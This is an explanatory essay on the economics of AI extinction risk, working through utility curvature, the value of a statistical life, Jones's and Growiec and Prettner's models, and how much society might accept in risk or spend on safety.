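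Other economists expect much less even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots can run factories on their own. The median economist predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year in this scenario. That would leave US GDP 25 percent higher in 2050 than in their overall forecast. The economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance.

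RAND, an American research institute, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth is an average of 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND's researchers state that this result assumes safe and aligned AI, which nobody has yet shown to be possible, and they present it as an upper bound on the benefits. Every growth forecast that leaves out catastrophe depends on the same assumption, though few forecasters say so.

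### When output and welfare move in opposite directions

Daron Acemoglu's growth model is unusual in comparing output with welfare. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu calculates AI's effect from the share of tasks it takes over and the savings on each. According to MIT Sloan, he assumed that companies could profitably use AI for only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, which would raise US GDP by about 1 percent. He made this estimate before AI systems could carry out long projects on their own.

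Acemoglu also considers new tasks that AI might create, some of which could harm people, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, he uses studies of social media to calculate that these tasks could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. A planner who used his welfare figure would reject this growth even if it carried no risk of extinction, whereas one who relied on GDP would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction to get it.

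The calculation is better as an illustration than as a forecast. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu offers no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be bad for people. According to the LessWrong critique, he also has no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. Acemoglu leaves new tasks out of his main estimate. The critics dispute the size of the harm, but even a smaller harm would make GDP overstate the benefit.

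### What the user has to add

Ruan (2026) reviews this field in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* and finds that economists generally use only output, productivity, income, consumer surplus or expected utility. Most of the growth forecasts above report only output, so a planner who uses one has to supply the welfare measure. The planner also has to extend the forecast beyond its last year, and that extension can account for most of the total value. For example, the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario ends in 2030 with the economy growing by 15 percent a year, and the value of the project depends mostly on whether that growth continues for two more years or twenty.

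Jones's earlier work on AI risk and the model by Growiec and Prettner include both utility and extinction, but they model production far more simply. Jones, for example, assumes a growth rate of 10 percent without modeling the tasks and investment behind it. A planner could take the growth path from one model and the chance of extinction from another, as long as both describe the same AI. Pairing GATE's growth path with a risk estimate meant for today's chatbots would make almost any project look worthwhile.

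## From consumption to utility: how much further riches are worth

A planner who counts only consumption would accept a 90 percent chance of extinction for a tenfold rise in it. To allow for the falling value of extra consumption and for the value of life itself, economists usually use one utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, scaled so that today's US average of about $40,000 equals 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Economists call this form constant relative risk aversion because a person with this utility function would pay the same share of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, however rich they were. The constant ū matters because death has a utility of zero and the other term is negative when γ is above 1, so without ū, life at any level of consumption would have lower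 utility than death.

If someone's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them at a curvature of γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2 and an eighth as much at γ = 3.

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year is worth as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. Utility rises slowly but without limit. At γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks toward zero, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Each doubling closes half of the remaining gap. At γ = 3, the gap is 1/(2c²), and each doubling closes three-quarters of it. Utility has a ceiling like this for any γ above 1.

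To find ū, Jones uses the value of a life-year:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Marginal utility, u′(c), is what one more unit of consumption adds to utility. Dividing a year's utility by u′(c) converts it into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Jones puts this multiple, v, at 6 for the United States today, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. With v = 6 at c = 1, ū is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3, so utility today is 6 in all three cases.

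If the AI project in the running example succeeds, c rises to 10. The risk cutoffs are

- γ = 1: utility rises to 6 + log 10 = 8.3, so p* = 1 − 6/8.3 = 28 percent
- γ = 2: utility rises to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, so p* = 13 percent
- γ = 3: utility rises to 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495, so p* = 7.6 percent

Both corrections lower the cutoff from 90 percent. If a life-year is worth six years of consumption but every dollar still counts the same, utility rises from 6 to 15 and the cutoff is 60 percent. The rest of the fall comes from the curvature of utility, which makes each extra dollar count for less as people get richer.

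If utility has a ceiling, consumption gains beyond the first tenfold barely matter. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), which is 14 percent at γ = 2 and 7.7 percent at γ = 3. Growth modelers disagree about whether AI could multiply incomes by two or by a thousand, but for a planner with γ = 3, any gain beyond a doubling justifies less than two percentage points of additional risk.

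### How long to keep using AI

The running example is a single gamble. In the simpler of his two models, Jones lets society choose how long to use a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk from T years of use arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

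e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start. Population and the discount rate multiply this total but do not change the best choice of T.

One more year of use puts the whole of utility at risk, at an expected cost of δ · u(c). It also raises consumption by g · c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), so the gain is g · c · u′(c). The planner should continue until the two are equal. Dividing both by δ · c · u′(c) gives the rule

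v(c) = g/δ

With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and that value rises as people get richer. How long society should use the AI therefore depends on how quickly the value rises.

| 10% growth, 1% yearly hazard | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
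|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption multiplied by | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

At γ = 1, v equals 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent.

With 10 percent growth and a 2 percent hazard, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never starts using the AI, whatever the value of γ. At that growth rate, the dividing line is a hazard of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Curvature affects how long to keep using the AI, but whether to start depends only on the growth rate, the hazard and the present value of life. Jones describes his two hazard rates as "completely made up", and nobody can yet measure the real one well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.7 percent.

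The rule also implies that rich and poor people will disagree. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8 percent. Jones (2011), in *Life and Growth*, argued that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a society that keeps getting richer comes to prefer safety to further growth.

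### The world without AI also grows

In Jones's second model, the risk is again one-off, but consumption now follows a path over time. It grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. The planner discounts future utility at an effective 2 percent a year, half of which reflects ordinary mortality. The last two rows of the table are his results, and the second row applies the same assumptions to the running example.

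| Risk cutoff | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold consumption, no other growth | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Tenfold consumption on top of 2% growth | 25% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth of 10% instead of 2% | 35%* | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption instead of 2% growth | 93%* | 7.1% | 2.6% |

*Calculated at γ = 1.01.

At γ of 2 or 3, ordinary growth cuts the cutoff by half or more. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and at γ = 2 each doubling closes half the gap to the ceiling without any risk from AI. The AI mostly brings forward gains that people would have had anyway. For infinite consumption, the effect of ordinary growth is to multiply the cutoff by

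1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

where g₀ is growth without AI and d is the effective discount rate. Both are 2 percent here, so the factor is one-half at γ = 2 and one-third at γ = 3. That turns 14 percent into 7.1 and 7.7 percent into 2.6.

When γ is near 1, utility has no low upper limit, so large gains in consumption keep adding to it. Growth of 10 percent a year that never ends eventually raises consumption far more than tenfold, and because those later gains still count, the cutoff is 35 percent, higher than in the running example.

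The median AI researcher's estimate of the risk is 5 percent. For 10 percent growth, this is far below the table's cutoff for γ = 1, almost exactly at the cutoff for γ = 2, and more than double the cutoff for γ = 3. These cutoffs assume that AI does not improve health. Jones finds that longer lives would raise the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 several times over.

At γ = 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers γ above 1, in line with much of the economics literature. It is reasonable in ethics to reject a parameter value because of its implications, but that doesn't show how people's own wellbeing responds to wealth, which economists study by looking at behavior.

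### What people's choices reveal about γ

One source of evidence on γ is how working hours respond to pay, which Chetty (2006) uses in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*. A 1 percent raise gives workers 1 percent more dollars per hour, but it also makes them richer, which lowers the value of each dollar by γ percent. If γ were 3, the utility from an hour's pay would fall by 2 percent, and people would work fewer hours. Studies of labor supply do not find sharp cuts in hours, so γ can't be very high.

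From 33 sets of estimates, Chetty calculates an average γ of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. People might keep working because consumption is more enjoyable, or more necessary, for those who have jobs. Studies of job loss find that consumption falls by less than 10 percent when people become unemployed, which limits how strong that link can be. Allowing for the strongest plausible link raises the average to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require hours to fall more sharply than any of the studies found.

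Studies of saving and investment often give higher values of γ. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from the relationship between consumption and returns on assets. They found that publication bias makes published estimates too high on average, and that economists assume even higher values in their models. After correcting for the bias, they get an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. At γ = 7, even infinite consumption would justify only a 2.7 percent risk in the running example.

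*New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* combines four methods, based on income tax schedules, saving, household demand and insurance. Its central estimate is 1.5, and its confidence interval excludes 1, the value in the British government's official guidance. With an elasticity of 1.5, the cutoff for the running example is 19 percent.

People's spending on safety is another check on γ, and it fits badly with a high value. If everyone has the same utility function, doubling a person's consumption should multiply the dollar value of a year of their life by 2.2 at γ = 1, by 4.3 at γ = 2 and by 8.5 at γ = 3. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) cites reviews in which the value of a statistical life rises by 0.7 to 1.5 percent for each 1 percent of income, so doubling income would multiply that value by between 1.6 and 2.8. The comparison is rough, because the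 first set of figures values a year of life and the second values a whole remaining life. But v = 6 also comes from spending on safety, and a planner who trusts that evidence for the value of life has some reason to trust it for γ too.

Much of this evidence puts γ between 1 and 2, which would put the cutoff for the running example between 28 and 13 percent. It doesn't settle whether γ is above 1, and therefore whether there is a ceiling. Hammitt (2026) points out that every way of estimating the marginal utility of income needs strong assumptions, which people do not always recognize, and concludes that the choice has to be a matter of judgment. The gap between estimates from labor markets and financial markets supports this conclusion, because the two should roughly agree if one number described how much people care about extra consumption. Chetty takes the gap as a sign that the standard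 theory does not explain how people behave under risk.

### New products and the ceiling

The formula has a ceiling because it treats consumption as a single quantity. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, the economist Philip Trammell objects that growth also brings new products. He imagines a society whose only product is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility levels off as people acquire more of them. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else, so the American's consumption, measured in horses, would have to be more than infinite.

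Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

Trammell argues that the pleasure the owner of a million horses would take in being Genghis Khan, on top of the world, comes from rank, not from consumption. If everyone in the Horde got a million horses, nobody would rise above anyone else, and he thinks the American would still be better off.

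Trammell thinks economists often make a mistake by treating new products as a problem of measuring inflation, to be solved by a better price index. Correcting the index requires estimating how much money would make up for not having the new product. For a loaf of bread twice the usual size, that amount is the price of another loaf, but there may be no amount that would make up for not having a smartphone when people still travelled by horse.

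His alternative adds up the utility from L different products, among which people divide their spending equally. Utility from each product has a ceiling, so the ceiling on total utility is proportional to L. If consumption and the number of products both double, people consume as much of each product as before but have twice as many products, so utility doubles.

The effect on the risk cutoff is large. With γ = 2, v = 6 and today's range of products set at L = 1, his utility function is L(7 − L/c). A project that multiplies consumption by ten then has these cutoffs:

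| Range of products | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13% |
| 10% wider | 21% |
| Twice as wide | 56% |
| Ten times as wide | 90% |

If the range of products grows as fast as consumption, the planner's cutoff is again 90 percent, the same as for someone who counts only consumption. By the same reasoning, a planner in Jones's first model would keep using the AI as long as the growth rate exceeded the hazard rate, so it would accept a hazard of 9 percent a year for growth of 10 percent.

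The higher figures in the table are probably far too high. In this model, everything that makes life worth living comes from products, so twice as many products make life twice as valuable. But much of what people would lose by dying, such as the company of their families, does not depend on the range of products for sale. Invention would also continue without AI, raising W₀ just as ordinary growth does. Even so, a 10 percent wider range of products moves the cutoff more than going from tenfold to infinite consumption does.

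Financial behavior gives the argument some support. When people choose between shares and bonds, they accept much lower returns in exchange for safety, as if γ were high. When they decide how much to save, they act as if γ were low, and put money aside although they expect to be richer later. Trammell suggests that people save partly because the future will offer new things to buy, which keeps extra money valuable. In his model the interest rate is

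r = ρ + γ(g − g_L)

where g_L is the growth rate of the product range. Suppose r is 2 points above ρ and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. An economist who ignores new products will conclude that γ is 1. If the range of products grows by 1 percent a year, the correct answer is 2. Curvature at any one moment can therefore be steep while the value of growth over decades remains high.

People may also behave this way because they get used to a higher standard of living, or because they want to keep up with neighbors who are also getting richer. Trammell does not claim that new products are probably the main reason.

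### Measuring utility through the value of life

Trammell explains in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that attitudes to financial risk reveal the curvature of utility at a given time, and saving reveals how the value of an extra dollar changes from one year to the next. Neither kind of evidence can show how fast utility itself has grown, and neither compares life with death, as a calculation about extinction must.

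Trammell and Jones therefore use the value of a statistical life, which is the utility a person expects from the rest of their life, divided by the utility of an extra dollar. The VSL has a historical record, and interest rates show how fast people expect the extra dollar to lose value. This gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + ρ − interest rate

The VSL grew by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars from 1940 to 2024, while the nominal interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. With ρ at 1 percent, lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, rising almost sevenfold over the period. A conventional calculation, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, shows roughly a doubling. The two economists take the difference as a sign that new and better goods have raised the ceiling on utility.

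The result depends heavily on the interest rate. The baseline rate is 1 percentage point above the rate on Treasury bills. Trammell and Jones report that if the right rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

The timing also fits the explanation poorly. In the baseline series, lifetime utility rose to nearly nine times its 1940 level by 1980, then fell by about half a percent a year. Those later decades brought home computers, the internet and smartphones, which should have raised the ceiling if any products did. The decline may come from the data, since the figures up to 1980 and the 2024 figure come from different sources, and Trammell doubts that joining them reveals much. He also lists other reasons why the VSL might have risen so fast before 1980. For example, people may have become more afraid of death because they stopped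 believing in heaven, or more aware of dangers at work. He regards the finding as weak evidence for several of these explanations.

An older estimate is even less precise. Greenwood and Uysal's *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (2004) builds new consumer goods into a model of US history and finds that welfare grew by between 1.5 and perhaps 10 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the measure. Over two centuries, the lower rate multiplies welfare by 20 and the higher by nearly 200 million.

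A planner who accepts the argument about new products still needs to know how many of them AI would bring, and growth forecasts don't include that. Trammell and Jones describe an economy that produces only food, with productivity rising by 5 percent a year, until someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises by only 1 percent a year. As people have their fill of food and spend more on music, GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent. Without the invention, real GDP would eventually be higher, but people would be worse off. In the post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) guesses that utility from today's goods has an upper limit, that future goods could raise that limit, and that new goods have already raised it many times.

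New products could also weaken the demand for safety. In Jones's models, people run out of worthwhile things to buy as they get richer, so they become less willing to risk their lives for more consumption. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that standard models overstate this shift. He concludes that people who care most about the long-term future might want to slow the invention of consumer goods for a while, even though such goods are a main source of progress in his model.

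### Incomes outside the evidence

Even without new products, the formula has to cover a much wider range of incomes than anyone has studied. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a guide to giving poor people's gains more weight, recommends treating the value of a dollar as constant below about $14,000 a year and above about $140,000, after tax and adjusted for household size. About 85 percent of US households fall between these limits, and academics know little about the value of extra income outside them. Consumption reaches $400,000 in the running example and $2.2 million with Jones's 55-fold gain.

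The formula gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. With v = 6 at the US average, the level at which life is no better than death is about $100 a year at γ = 1, $5,700 at γ = 2 and $11,000 at γ = 3. Trammell treats $1,000, roughly the global poverty line, as a cautiously high figure for the income that makes life worth living. Many people live on between $1,000 and $11,000 a year, and they plainly want to stay alive. A constant γ of 3 therefore gives the wrong answer at a quarter of average US consumption, which is a reason to doubt it at fifty times the average.

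How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. If γ is 1 up to $140,000, the range where there is evidence, and 2 beyond it, the cutoff for the tenfold project is 24 percent, compared with 28 percent if γ stays at 1. For infinite consumption, the same change lowers the cutoff from 100 percent to 27 percent. If γ is instead 2 up to $140,000 and 1 beyond it, the cutoff for a tenfold gain rises only from 13 to 14 percent, but infinite consumption again becomes worth any risk short of certain death. Data on today's households can therefore narrow the cutoff for a tenfold gain, but the cutoff for a singularity depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve at incomes where nobody has measured it.

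## What a life is worth against consumption

Most of the cutoffs in the last section assume that v is 6, so a year of life is worth as much as six years of consumption. This figure determines how much better a person's present life is than death, so an error in it changes the acceptable risk of extinction at every value of γ. The figure comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### What people pay for safety

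People often accept small risks of death for more money, or pay to avoid them. Suppose a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar, safer job. If 10,000 people take it, the danger will kill one of them a year on average, and together they will earn an extra $10 million a year. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then $10 million. This figure adds up what many people want for taking a small risk, and doesn't measure what any one of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

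Economists estimate the VSL from such wage premiums, from spending on products such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, or from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Wage studies can mislead if dangerous jobs are also unpleasant in other ways, or if the people who take them mind danger less than most.

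Someone with consumption c and a chance π of dying has an expected utility of (1 − π) × u(c). Each unit of added risk lowers this by u(c), and each extra dollar of consumption raises it by about u′(c) when π is small. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore u(c)/u′(c), as Lashkari sets out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. A high VSL can mean that people value their lives highly or that an extra dollar adds little to their utility.

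The average American has about 40 years left to live, so a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 per remaining year. Dividing that by annual consumption of $40,000 gives 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

Both steps can be done differently. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts US consumption at $56,000 per person, which lowers v to about 4.5. Dividing by 40 treats a year of life in old age as worth as much today as the coming year. If people discount their own later years at 3 percent, the coming year is worth about $430,000 and v is nearly 11. Medical researchers often use much lower values. They frequently cite a threshold of $50,000 for a year in good health, which would be at least $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold has no particular moral significance.

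These are the cutoffs for the project that multiplies consumption by ten:

| Value of a life-year | v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (updated medical threshold) | 2.5 | 48% | 26% | 17% |
| $250,000, with consumption of $56,000 | 4.5 | 34% | 17% | 9.9% |
| $250,000, with consumption of $40,000 | 6 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| $430,000 (later years discounted) | 10.8 | 18% | 7.7% | 4.4% |

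Once γ is known, v also fixes the zero point. Present consumption divided by the zero point equals

(1 + (γ − 1)v)^(1/(γ−1))

At γ = 2, this ratio is 1 + v. With v = 6, present consumption is seven times the zero point, which gives the $5,700 a year in the last section. The more people pay to stay alive, the lower the zero point must be.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) assumes that society will build advanced AI despite its risks and asks how much it should spend to make the technology safer. He uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

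In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption c and safety spending x for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period there is a single chance δ(x) that everyone dies, and more spending makes it smaller. The person maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the utility of life after the danger has passed and β discounts it to the present. They should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar costs as much utility as it is expected to save:

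u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what the dollar would have added to consumption. On the right, the amount by which the dollar lowers the risk multiplies the value of the life at stake. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η. He sets the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. The product of the three is 1.8 percent.

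Jones's full model specifies how the risk responds to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With γ = 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving either the risk or the VSL reduces the best share to 8.3 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 percent.

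These results count only people alive today. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the share to 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the portion of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent. The best share was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

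However, the 15.8 percent is inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate it. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Spending all of it is assumed to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents each in benefits.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula compares a life worth 180 years of consumption with one year of sacrifice, although people would make the sacrifice in each of the ten years. If all ten years count, the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline and would be zero in most of the simulations. With one future generation included, the best amount is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

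Much of the case for spending still holds after this correction, because 1 percent is a low estimate of the risk. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the median answer among AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

A simpler test does not need the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year, about $290 billion, is therefore worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by at least 1 in 12,000. An extra $1 billion needs to lower it by only 3 in 10 million. Global spending on AI's existential risk was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in *Future-proofing*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by DT Next. It is very likely that a well-chosen extra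 $1 billion could pass this test, but nobody knows whether $290 billion would.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument with the methods that US agencies already use. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is

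1. 181,500 American lives, on average
2. $1.27 trillion, at a VSL of $7 million
3. $646 billion, after discounting for ten years at 7 percent

About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. These assumptions are cautious. With a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

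The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. Jones's baseline implies that the same money would lower the risk from AI by 0.005 points, a twentieth of what they assume. Very little of the package concerns AI, since they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics.

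Effectiveness is also hard to estimate because it is unclear what the money would buy. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. Lashkari similarly notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If they are right, a safety budget understates the cost, because society also gives up some growth. A planner then has to go back to comparing W₀ and W₁.

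### A zero point of one dollar

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* makes that comparison and finds much lower cutoffs than Jones does. Growiec and Prettner suppose that consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and by up to 40 percent with one. At 30 percent growth and a pure time preference of 3 percent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent at γ = 1, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and 0.001 percent at γ = 2. (One passage gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, apparently because the probability 0.0028 acquired a percent sign.)

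They treat a γ of 1.5 as realistic and conclude that with γ above 1, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, Jones's cutoff was 4.9 percent, thousands of times higher than 0.001 percent. The zero point can explain this gap. Growth cannot, because faster growth should make the planner more willing to take the risk.

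Growiec and Prettner use the same utility function as GATE, which equals zero when c is 1, so everything depends on the unit of consumption. The paper defines c as consumption divided by a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies, but for the starting value it says only that it uses "today's consumption level". Their results reveal the number. At γ = 1, the cutoff is

p* = [(0.30 − 0.0175)/0.03] / [log c₀ + 0.30/0.03] = 9.42/(log c₀ + 10)

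c₀ must be about 47,000 for this to equal 45.4 percent, the figure before rounding. The same value reproduces the cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

The value of c₀, about 47,000, looks like annual consumption in dollars. If it is, the zero point is one dollar a year, but people do not consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. At γ = 2, v is c₀ − 1, or about 47,000, so a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or $2.2 billion. US agencies use a value closer to $250,000.

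Resetting v to 6, and leaving the growth rates and the discount rate as they are, gives very different results:

| | v implied by the paper | Cutoff in the paper | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| γ = 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

At γ = 1, the choice of zero point does little harm because utility depends on the logarithm of consumption, and the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8. When γ is above 1, a person who starts at 47,000 times the zero point is almost at the ceiling of utility, so even explosive growth can add very little to their life. With v = 6, the person starts further below the ceiling, which leaves some room for growth to raise their utility.

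The correction changes the paper's main conclusion. A 5 percent risk of immediate extinction is far above the published cutoffs for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, but below both recalculated cutoffs. The 10 to 25 percent risk that several AI company leaders have mentioned would still be above the recalculated cutoff for γ = 2.

The value placed on life also affects how the planner treats later risks. Growiec and Prettner report that at γ = 1.5 the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With v = 6, the planner would accept it after 63 years. Few people would find that acceptable, and the planner's willingness results more from the 3 percent discount rate than from the value of life.

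Their finding that safety is worth a great deal is more robust. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With v = 6, the figure is still 80 percent. Because income grows by 30 percent a year, the remaining fifth would, after a decade, be more than twice what people consume today.

One could defend a low zero point by setting it at Trammell's $1,000 a year instead of a dollar. If present consumption is $47,000 and γ = 2, v is then 46 and the cutoff in their model is 1.2 percent. This zero point is more believable than the $5,700 that v = 6 implies, but it implies that a year of life is worth about $2.2 million, many times what Americans' choices suggest.

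With γ = 2 at every income, no single constant can match both what Americans pay for safety and poor people's wish to stay alive. For a gamble between today's consumption, much higher consumption, and death, the planner should choose the constant that matches v, because v directly measures the value of today's life relative to death. The calculation also uses the value of further riches, but not the utility of someone living on $1,000 a year. A planner who wanted to include the world's poorest people, or a catastrophe that left survivors in poverty, would need a utility function that also worked at low incomes.

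### From small risks to extinction

The evidence for v comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, but the cutoffs above reach 10 percent and more. Multiplying the VSL by risks that large produces absurd sums. It implies that a person would pay $5 million, which few people have, to avoid a 50 percent chance of death.

A utility function avoids this problem because each dollar becomes more painful to give up as a person gets poorer. At γ = 2 and v = 6, someone would give up a share 6p/(1 + 6p) of their consumption for the rest of their life to avoid a one-off risk p. This share is 5.7 percent for a 1 percent risk, 37.5 percent for a 10 percent risk and 75 percent for a 50 percent risk. Multiplying v by p would instead give 6, 60 and 300 percent.

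This makes the large numbers possible but doesn't show that people would behave this way. The Covid-19 pandemic is one of the few tests. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent mortality risk is worth $30,000 per person, or 35 percent of GDP per head, and Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Covid-19 mostly killed older people with fewer years left and giving up output removed only part of the risk. Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount.

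The VSL also rises too slowly with income to fit a high γ, a problem that came up with Trammell and Jones's figures. The studies that Lashkari cites find that the VSL rises by only 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent, while the formula implies that the value of a life-year rises by γ + 1/v percent. With v = 6, matching those studies would require a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. The cutoff for the tenfold project would then be between 49 percent, at the lowest γ, and 33 percent, at the highest.

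One answer is that these studies may not show how a whole society's attitude changes as it grows richer over decades, which is what matters for AI. A planner can also take v from the price of risk and γ from other evidence, such as saving or working hours. But at γ = 2, this commits the planner to the bold forecast that a year of life would be worth $28 million once consumption had risen tenfold, compared with $2.4 million if its value rose in proportion to consumption.

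The effect of income also raises the question of whose VSL to use for a danger to everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) reports that GDP per head and estimates of the VSL are both about half as large in Europe as in the US. If that pattern holds elsewhere, v is about the same in rich and poor countries, and a planner can use one cutoff for all of them even though the dollar values differ.

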